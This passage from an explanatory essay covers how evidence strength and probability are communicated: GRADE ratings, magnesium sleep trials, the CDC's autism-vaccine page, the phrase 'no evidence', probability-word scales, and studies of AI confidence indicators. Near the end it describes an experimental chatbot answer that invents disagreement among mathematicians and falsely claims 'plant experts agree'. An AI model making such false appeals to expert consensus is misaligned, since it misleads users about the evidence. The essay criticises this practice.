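| The evidence is strong | Good studies leave little doubt | The studies are few, flawed or contradictory |

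An advertiser can call a product "evidence-based" because of one favourable study, while customers assume that the evidence is strong. A chatbot that learned the phrase from both advertisements and medical guidelines can mislead its readers in the same way without anyone intending it.

### How GRADE rates evidence

Medicine has a more precise vocabulary for the strength of evidence. An international working group began developing GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) in 2000, and many organizations that write medical guidelines use it. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes.

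The starting rating depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who chose or happened to receive different treatments, traditionally starts at "low". Newer guidance lets it start at "high" if reviewers use a stricter test for bias, but it usually then loses levels because of that test. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem, each of which can lower the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious.

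| Reason to rate down | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The methods could have distorted the results, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies used different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question |
| Imprecision | There were too few participants to pin down the effect |
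| Publication bias | Researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is large (usually at least a halving or doubling of risk), if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

The result is one of four ratings. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate" means that they are moderately confident. "Low" means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably is.

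These ratings describe how certain the evidence is, not how likely a treatment is to work. High-certainty evidence can show that a treatment does nothing. GRADE treats recommendations to patients as a separate step because they also depend on harms, costs and preferences. Reviewers who follow GRADE's suggested phrasing write that a treatment "reduces" pain if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate and "may reduce" it if low. Here "probably" describes the quality of the evidence, whereas in everyday speech it means only that something is more likely than not.

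### Magnesium for sleep

The earlier figures for magnesium and migraines were invented, but there are real trials of magnesium for sleep. *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults* (Mah and Pitre, 2021) found three randomised trials, from Iran, Germany and the United States, with 151 participants in total. Two of the trials, with 55 participants in total, measured how long people took to fall asleep. Those who took magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner than those who took a placebo (95% confidence interval 7 to 27 minutes).

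For this outcome, the evidence started at "high" because the trials were randomised. In none of the trial reports did the researchers explain how they had assigned people to groups or concealed the assignment, so Mah and Pitre took off one level for risk of bias. They took off another for imprecision because there were only 55 people, which left a rating of "low". For deep sleep, which only one trial with 12 participants had measured, they took off a third level because deep sleep is an indirect sign of less insomnia, and the rating fell to "very low". In the largest trial, with 100 participants, both groups improved by about the same amount on a sleep questionnaire.

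Mah and Pitre concluded that the research was too poor for doctors to make well-informed recommendations, but that the trials may support taking magnesium because it is cheap and easy to get. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about certainty and the second is about what to do when a mistake would have minor consequences. The claim that magnesium helps older people sleep was therefore "evidence-based" if that means some evidence exists, but not if it means the evidence is strong.

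*Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep* (Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial, in which 155 German adults aged 18 to 65 took either magnesium or a placebo for four weeks. On an insomnia scale from 0 to 28, scores fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and 2.3 with the placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with a confidence interval of 0.0 to 3.3. No other measure, including fatigue, stress, mood and two other sleep scales, differed significantly between the groups. The magnesium capsules also contained glycine, an amino acid that may itself affect sleep.

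A patient might care more about the chance of a noticeable benefit. Schuster and colleagues counted a fall of at least 6 points as clinically significant. Among people who finished the trial, 26 on magnesium (38%) had a fall that large, compared with 15 on the placebo (23%). This sounds better than an average difference of 1.6 points, but it is based on few people and comes from the same barely significant comparison.

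The trial also shows why later studies may disagree. Schuster and colleagues planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, but reported an effect of 0.2. A simple comparison of two groups this size would detect an effect of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time, so even if magnesium does help a little, most trials like this one would miss it.

*Examining the Effects of Supplemental Magnesium on Self-Reported Anxiety and Sleep Quality*, a systematic review, covers eight studies of sleep, of which five were broadly positive, two were negative and one was mixed. Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026), in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, still describe the research as inconsistent. A chatbot could say that magnesium may improve sleep slightly, but that the trials are small and have mixed results. That is only a few words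 longer than "magnesium is an evidence-based sleep aid", and it covers both the likely size of the effect and the quality of the evidence.

### What a yes-or-no label hides

Weak evidence is common in medicine. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, took a random sample of 2,428 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They could analyse 1,567 treatments and other interventions. Only 87 of these (5.6%) had high-quality evidence on the first main outcome, showed a statistically significant benefit and were judged effective by the reviewers.

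Howick and colleagues conclude only that most of the interventions lack the support of high-quality evidence. Many of them may work. But the full title describes most of them as "not effective according to high quality evidence", which a reader could take to mean that good studies have shown the other 94% to be useless. The sample probably also makes medicine look more uncertain than it is, since reviewers have little reason to study treatments that nobody doubts, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes. And the result depends on GRADE ratings by many teams, who may not all have been equally strict.

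The study's figures on harm are also easy to misread. Researchers had measured harms for only 577 of the interventions, and 127 of those had statistically significant evidence of harm. That is 8% of all the interventions but 22% of those with measured harms. Quoting the 8% as the share of treatments that do harm wrongly counts the 990 unmeasured interventions as harmless.

If "evidence-based" required high-certainty evidence of benefit, about 94% of these interventions would not qualify, and a treatment supported by moderately good trials would get the same label as a worthless one. If one favourable study were enough, useless remedies could qualify by luck. Moving the threshold only changes which treatments get the wrong label. GRADE's four ratings keep more information than a single yes-or-no label, and a chatbot can express them in ordinary words.

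### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say on its website that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. The page, *Autism and Vaccines*, now describes the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

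The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" has stayed on the page, with an asterisk. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reported that, according to the original footnote, the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. In July 2026 the CDC replaced that footnote with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. It changed nothing else, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), and the disputed wording was still there in September.

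Both sides of the dispute over the CDC's new page on autism and vaccines claim the label "evidence-based". A health department spokesman told Axios (2025) that the page reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", while FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) rejected that description in its headline.

If "evidence-based" means that some evidence exists, the old statement easily qualifies. FactCheck.org quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics as saying that since 1998 researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies with over 5.6 million people and found no link. For the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), the statement also qualifies if the term means that strong evidence exists. The CDC acknowledges on the page that official reviews found no association "with a high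 strength of evidence".

The agency's argument is stronger for some other vaccines. It quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine report, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship" between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Government reviews in 2014 and 2021 also found too little evidence to decide either way. So "vaccines do not cause autism" covers many products, and researchers have tested some of them more directly than others.

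But researchers have tested the suspected mechanisms across several vaccines at once. FactCheck.org describes studies of a mercury-based preservative, of the number of proteins and sugars in early vaccines, and of aluminium, which manufacturers add to strengthen the immune response. The aluminium study followed more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association with autism. These studies make a hidden effect much less likely, though they don't replace a separate study of every vaccine. Anders Hviid, who worked on the Danish research, called the CDC's argument "a reversal of the burden of proof".

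The CDC asks studies to rule out even the possibility of an effect, which no study can do. Suppose researchers compared 600,000 vaccinated children with 600,000 similar unvaccinated ones and found that exactly 1% of each group had autism. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 0.036 percentage points in each direction, so the result would be compatible with one extra case, or one fewer, per 2,800 vaccinated children. A larger study would narrow this range but could not reduce it to zero. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that by this reasoning pregnant women should stop driving, since nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism.

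The agency also objects that the MMR studies are observational. Observational studies do have weaknesses, which is why they start at a lower rating than randomised trials in GRADE, but a randomised trial would mean deliberately leaving some children unprotected against measles. Researchers have to use the best evidence they can ethically get, as doctors should under Sackett's definition of evidence-based medicine.

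On the same page, the CDC is far less strict with evidence that points towards a link. It cites a correlation between rising autism rates and rising aluminium exposure, which Mandell calls the weakest kind of epidemiological evidence. It also picks out one result from the Danish study, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in children born in certain years. The journal's editor noted that the study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. At a 5% false positive rate, about 27 of those would look significant even if aluminium had no effect. In July 2026 the page still cited a hepatitis B vaccine study that its publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

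"Not ruled out" also doesn't indicate how likely something is. The phrase could describe an event with a 40% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. A more informative answer would be that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism, that studies of suspected ingredients have found none either, and that researchers have studied some infant vaccines less directly. A chatbot that searches the web may well find the CDC's page instead, and most systems have good reason to trust the agency's name.

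### Two meanings of "no evidence"

In August 2026, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. Many studies have looked for this link, so "no evidence" here means that it is very probably not real. In other cases, "no evidence" means only that nobody has looked.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to this double use in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, headlines reported "no evidence" that the virus spread between people or that a new strain was more transmissible. Both claims turned out to be true. Other headlines reported "no evidence" that vaccines had killed 45,000 people or caused miscarriages, by which journalists meant that the claims were false. Alexander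 argues that readers who had seen the earlier headlines turn out to be misleading had little reason to find the later ones reassuring.

He blames a habit from statistics. Researchers start from a "null hypothesis" that nothing interesting is going on, and they keep it unless a study gives a surprising enough result. That convention works inside a study, but outside it people start to treat whatever null hypothesis the researchers chose as an established fact.

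Alexander then challenges readers to find a definition of "no evidence" that would not mislead in any of these four cases:

- **Parachutes.** A medical journal once published a tongue-in-cheek paper which noted that nobody had run a trial to show that they prevent injuries. Everyday observation is enough.
- **Alien abductions.** Hundreds of people say that it happened to them, which in court would be a lot of testimony. Here everyday reports are not enough.
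- **Homeopathy.** Dozens of peer-reviewed studies support it, but what scientists know about chemistry makes it so implausible that flaws in the studies are a better explanation.
- **Henry VIII's spleen.** Probably nobody ever examined it, yet he surely had one.

"No peer-reviewed study supports it" would be misleading about parachutes and the spleen, and false about homeopathy. "There is no reason at all to believe it" would be false about the abductions. These examples are good grounds for thinking that no rule about which kinds of evidence count can replace judging how likely a claim was to begin with and how much each piece of evidence should change that likelihood.

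### What a null result does to a probability

The effect of a null result, meaning one in which a study fails to find an effect, depends mostly on the study's *power*, the chance that it would detect the effect if it were real. If P is the probability before the study and α is the false positive rate, then

P(effect is real | null result) = P(1 − power) / [P(1 − power) + (1 − P)(1 − α)]

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before it is tested, and the false positive rate is 5%. A small study with 20% power would miss a real effect 80% of the time, and if there were no effect, it would find nothing 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability that the claim is true is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or about 46%. After a null result from a study with 90% power, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%.

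| What researchers have done | Probability of a real effect | A more accurate phrase than "no evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 50% | "Nobody has tested this" |
| A study with 20% power, which found nothing | 46% | "One small study found no effect, but it would probably have missed one" |
| A study with 90% power, which found nothing | 10% | "A large study looked for this and did not find it" |

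A journalist could write "no evidence" in all three cases. About 13 independent null results from studies with 20% power would lower the probability as much as one null result from the study with 90% power.

The starting probability matters just as much. If someone is 99.9% sure that parachutes prevent injuries, a null result from a study with 90% power should leave them about 99% sure. If the probability that homeopathy works starts at one in a thousand, a favourable trial with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate raises it to less than 2%. Ninety favourable trials would make it almost certain that homeopathy works if each were an independent test. Anyone who still rejects homeopathy after that has to believe that the trials share some fault, such as poor methods or unpublished failures. That may well be right, and people can check the trials for such faults.

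Within a day, Alexander found a real example, which he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*. The Financial Times had run a "no evidence" headline about whether the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was less severe, after a single study failed to find a difference. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, and it later rose to 80%. If the study was the only reason for the fall, forecasters gave it about the weight that the formula gives to a null result from a study with 37% power. Someone who read only the headline could not have known that forecasters treated the study as a reason to be only somewhat less confident.

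### Is the phrase dishonest?

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, thinks Alexander is too kind. His "Law of No Evidence" holds that any claim that there is "no evidence" for something is itself evidence of "bullshit". He thinks officials use the phrase to let the public hear that a claim is false and, if anyone objects, retreat to the safer statement that no peer-reviewed trial has proved it. He compares this to applying the rules of a criminal court to everyday life. A court should exclude some facts and presume innocence because a wrongful conviction is so serious, but a detective may know who committed a crime long before there is enough evidence for an arrest, and should act on that knowledge.

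Mowshowitz formulated the law after hearing that there was "no evidence" that suspending the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine had made people more hesitant to get vaccinated. At the time, he was answering worried questions about the suspension, and vaccinations had dropped sharply. This was evidence, though not conclusive, since other things could have caused the drop.

Several people who replied to him accepted that the phrase is misleading but doubted that it is deliberate. Some thought scientists and officials are honestly confused because they were trained to believe that observations don't count until they pass a threshold. Others thought people say it to sound serious in front of their colleagues, or because officials get punished for judgments that turn out wrong. One reader worried that calling the phrase a weapon would turn a fixable problem of wording into a quarrel about who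 is a bad person. Another argued that ordinary readers hear "no evidence" as "experts disapprove of this" and don't take it literally.

The objections about motive are convincing, since confusion and caution explain most of the examples without a plot. The law is also too broad. In a legitimate sense, there is "no evidence" that MMR causes autism, and a reader who took the phrase as a sign of dishonesty would trust a correct statement less. As one reply pointed out, failing to find something after a nearly exhaustive search is solid evidence that it isn't there. In that case, the speaker should describe the search.

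Alexander suggests "no evidence either way" for a claim that nobody has investigated. For a claim that scientists reject, he would write "Scientists: Snake Oil Doesn't Work", which makes it clear that the judgment belongs to fallible people. He thinks it is best to find out why some people believe the claim and explain what is wrong with their reasons. One reader objected that "no evidence either way" still sounds as if someone had looked. A person who hasn't opened the fridge, for example, would just say they haven't checked for milk. "Nobody has tested this" avoids that problem. The same reader asked how strongly the scientists hold their view, which a probability or a GRADE rating would answer.

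*Heuristic*, a post about official statements during the pandemic, proposes a test that needs no mathematics, which is to replace "no evidence" with "no reason" and see whether the sentence still seems true. "There is no evidence that holding on to the tail of a plane during take-off is dangerous" might seem true if "evidence" means a formal study, but "there is no reason to think it dangerous" is absurd. A commenter pointed out that "there is no reason to suggest that vaccines cause autism" isn't obviously right or wrong to someone who hasn't seen the research. The test works when common sense is a good guide, so it is least useful for the technical questions people often ask chatbots.

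### The medical case for a high bar

Doctors have reason to distrust claims that merely sound plausible. In the 1980s, many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but two of them turned out to increase the risk of death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking those two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

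Most new ideas in medicine also fail. If one in ten proposed treatments works, a treatment with a favourable trial has only a 67% chance of working if the trial had 90% power, and a 31% chance if it had 20% power. An agency that recommended every treatment with one good result would often be wrong. One commenter on *Heuristic* added that a person who acts on a rumour takes the risk alone, whereas a health authority takes it on behalf of the public. The post itself acknowledges that treating claims as false until a careful study supports them is far better than what came before.

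These are strong arguments for caution about recommending drugs, but they are weaker as a general rule for what to believe or say, because the right threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If acting on a false claim loses C and acting on a true one gains B, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the claim is true exceeds C / (B + C). For a cheap, safe remedy whose possible benefit might be ten times the possible loss, the threshold is about 9%. For a drug whose possible harm equals its possible benefit, it is 50%. So Mah and Pitre's tolerance for magnesium and a regulator's suspicion of a new heart drug can both be reasonable.

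A high bar for evidence also protects people only if doing nothing is the safer choice. It was safer for the heart patients, but not when officials waited for proof that a new virus could spread between people. When the CDC demands that vaccine studies rule out every possibility of harm, it gives no weight to the diseases that unvaccinated children may catch. GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in such cases, for instance when a treatment might save a dying patient, as long as the people making it state openly that the evidence is weak.

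The medical argument doesn't require anyone to say "no evidence" when they mean "not enough evidence to recommend it". A health agency can set its standard of evidence as high as it likes and still tell people that a treatment looks promising, that nobody has tested it properly, and that the agency won't recommend it until someone has.

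## How readers understand probability words, percentages and confidence labels

Replacing "no evidence" with "probably not" helps only if readers take "probably not" to mean roughly what the writer meant. In March 1951, for example, an official American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

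Kent then asked the other members of the board what probability they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The members had worked through the draft together and agreed on the sentence, which was vague enough that those who thought an attack improbable and those who expected one could both accept it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the intelligence was rarely good enough to justify such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead, and chose phrases for five levels of probability between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They kept "possible" for things that analysts couldn't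 rule out but had too little evidence to give odds for, and wanted to ban "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

Some offices pinned the table to the wall, but Kent gave up trying to make it official. Wark's later survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms.

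### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies now have an official table of probability words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as ICD 203. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, has a different one, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

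| US intelligence | Probability | Climate panel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

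An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". At 85%, the analyst would write "very likely" and the climate scientist only "likely". The climate scientist's scale has overlapping ranges, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", though the guidance tells authors to choose the most informative wording. A chatbot that writes "likely" doesn't usually indicate which scale, if either, it is using.

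Both organisations use "confidence" to mean the strength of the evidence, which they report separately from the probability. Intelligence analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their own understanding of the topic. Climate authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. A reader who sees only "medium confidence" therefore can't tell whether the evidence is limited or the experts disagree.

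Under the guidance, climate authors should not treat confidence as a probability. They also should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is, because the phrase means that the chances are roughly even. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may drop the qualifiers and state a fact.

The two organisations disagree about whether to combine the scales. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University report that such sentences had confused senior readers. The CIA's public statement on the origin of COVID-19 combined the two, expressing "low confidence" that one explanation was "more likely", but ODNI's rule covers analytic reports, not remarks to the press. Climate authors may combine the two. If they give only a likelihood, the reader should assume that confidence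 is high or very high.

Readers may have to interpret probability words, confidence labels and conditions in the same passage. According to Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, is "very likely" to weaken this century, which means a probability of at least 90%. They have high confidence in the decline but low confidence in its size, because the evidence is good enough to show the direction of the change but too weak to show how large it will be. They also have "medium confidence" that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. If it did collapse, abrupt shifts in regional weather would be "very likely", but that probability of at least 90% applies only if a collapse happens.

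The passage doesn't give the probability of a collapse, which is probably what a European farmer would most like to know. "Medium confidence" that it won't happen is compatible with a 2% or a 20% chance that it will. There may have been good reason not to give a number, but many readers will supply their own.

Even specialists have trouble with the system. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three special reports by the panel, notes criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. In the 2021 summary, for example, one sentence says that rain and snowfall over land have "likely" increased since 1950, and faster since the 1980s, and then adds "medium confidence" in brackets. That label might apply to the whole sentence or only to the part about the 1980s. If it applies to the whole sentence, the authors gave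 a likelihood without the high confidence that the guidance expects.

### How lay readers take the climate panel's words

An official scale works only if readers know it or already interpret its terms the same way. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) with 223 volunteers from in and around the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

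One group saw only the words, while another could open the official table at any time by clicking a button. The figures below are the shares of readers whose whole range fell within the official range.

| Term | Official meaning | Words only (65 readers) | Table one click away (67 readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
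| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. But about half of each group thought "very unlikely" always meant a probability above 10%. Readers' best estimates were consistently too close to the middle of the scale, and most people put some terms in the wrong order at least once.

Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences to get enough uses of the negative terms, which made some of them hard to follow. For example, participants read that it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue" to become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which suggests that the double negatives don't explain the poor results.

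Budescu and other colleagues found similar results with a nationally representative American sample in 2012 and with people in 24 countries in 2014. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, when the panel means less than 10%. That average could exaggerate the problem, because a minority who took the sentence to mean its opposite would raise it considerably. Still, most participants in the 2014 study read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked.

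Printing the numbers beside the words helped more than providing a table. In the 2014 study, it doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the panel intended, though doubling a small share can still leave most readers outside the official range. It also brought readings in different languages closer together. Some readers may simply copy the number from "very likely (more than 90%)" into the answer box, but that matters little because the aim is for them to come away with that number. A chatbot developer who defines "likely" on a help page is repeating the table approach, which did little good even when the definitions were one click away.

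### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Probability words also convey information that numerical scales don't capture. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments, with 4,150 participants in total, to compare "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability". These are equivalent on the panel's scale, and readers gave them similar numbers.

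In one experiment, 481 people in Britain took "it is unlikely" to mean a 24% chance on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean 19%, but they drew opposite conclusions from the two phrases. When they had to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the river being far away, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". When a scientist in a televised discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility".

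In another experiment, researchers attributed four versions of a forecast to the IPCC and asked 802 people how many scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast.

| Forecast | Scientists thought to agree | Readers who focused on its happening |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 3 °C is unlikely | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability of 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability of 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
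| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

Juanchich and colleagues suggest two reasons. In conversation, people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounded too sure, so the word suggests disagreement. People also use it for outcomes beyond the range of the data. When participants saw a graph of sea-level forecasts and had to name an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose a value that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Many readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean that no evidence supports the outcome.

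The effect varied. In an experiment with newspaper headlines, it was very large for warming in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) and small for falling rainfall in Africa (0.21). In another, it disappeared for a forecast that assumed high emissions and so went beyond what participants expected. This suggests that the word is only part of the cause. Someone who is convinced that the planet will warm by 2 °C, and believes scientists think so too, has reason to suspect that a scientist who calls it "unlikely" is in the minority. The wording made no difference to participants' worry in the experiment shown in the table, but it made a clear difference in the next.

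Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low probabilities backed by good evidence. This is sensible for a rare but serious side effect, since a patient told there is "a small chance" of liver damage may watch for symptoms, while one told it is "unlikely" may ignore them. The researchers accept "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. But a phrase that makes scientists seem to agree more is an improvement only if they do agree. An answer can say directly how much scientists agree when that matters to the question.

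### People and models attach different numbers to the words

Psychologists have spent decades measuring the probabilities people associate with words such as "possible" and "likely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compares these data with the numbers that language models attach to the same words and reports that they differ substantially. A reader can therefore take a word to mean a very different probability from the one the model attaches to it, with no one in a position to ask which was meant.

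The same paper introduces VOCAL, a method for estimating the probability that each of a model's uncertainty words corresponds to. It collects the model's answers, notes the uncertainty word in each and checks which answers are correct. It then looks for the set of probabilities, one for each word, that best fits the pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes "likely" in 200 answers, of which 170 are correct, and "possibly" in 100, of which 70 are correct. For this model, "likely" would mean about 85% and "possibly" about 70%, much higher than most people would take "possibly" to mean.

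A developer can use a table to convert a model's probability words into numbers, but readers can't, and they would need a different table for each model. So the developer has to either train the model to use the words as people do or show readers the number. Whether a model's choice of words reflects its confidence is a separate question.

Researchers also have to measure how confident an answer sounds separately from whether readers believe it, because a person may think that an answer sounds 95% certain and still be sure that it is wrong. To do this, Terranova and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of each language in their study and showed them multiple-choice questions with an AI's answers. Going only by the phrasing, the participants gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer.

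### Hedged and labelled answers from AI

Early experiments suggested that hedges make people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers. In 2024 Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. Neither phrase shows how unsure the system is.

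Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models' standard answers were correct. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers' judgments became more accurate. The models in these studies are long out of date, but there is little reason to think that readers now respond differently to length.

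The largest recent study is by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), who describe interviews, a survey and an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* Much of the work took place at Meta. They began by showing eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, various designs for displaying an AI's confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". They did not agree on what a percentage meant. Here are some of the ways they understood a figure such as "85% confident":

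- The answer has an 85% chance of being correct.
- 85% of the content of the answer is correct.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer, so the user doesn't need to.

Several people switched from one meaning to another within a single interview. If an answer contains 20 statements and 85% of its content is correct, the reader should expect three errors, but if the whole answer has an 85% chance of being correct, there will usually be none. A reader who thinks the system has already checked the answer will have no reason to look for errors. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that people can interpret the same percentage differently.

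The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% thought so for legal advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Almost everyone said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods.

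In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration or taking the right dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either correct or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same message, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or the icons together with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful.

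The confidence level people saw made little difference to how accurate they thought the answer was. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer 3.77 on average. People who saw a low-confidence one rated it 3.62, which is still above the midpoint. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-confidence group gave a higher rating than about 57% of the low-confidence group.

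Percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly below the plain labels and the source icons, but by only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The lower trust may have been warranted, since some of the answers were wrong and "30%" is a blunter warning than "low confidence".

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct. The differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness had by far the largest effect. Trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But people soon learn to ignore a "low confidence" label if a system attaches it to everything.

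The experiment can't show whether accurate confidence indicators help people. To separate the effects, the researchers showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so an "85%" carried no information about whether the answer was correct. Participants also saw only one answer to someone else's question, whereas a regular user could learn over weeks whether a chatbot's 85% is reliable.

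One of the designs also confused expert agreement with probability. To sound confident about the snake plant, the chatbot claimed that "plant experts agree". To sound doubtful about the moving block, it warned that there might be disagreement in "the math world", though the question needed only Newton's second law. A model that can't do a calculation reliably should say it is unsure rather than invent a dispute among mathematicians. People still found answers with source icons and sentences like these the most informative for judging accuracy, so a false appeal to experts can seem helpful.

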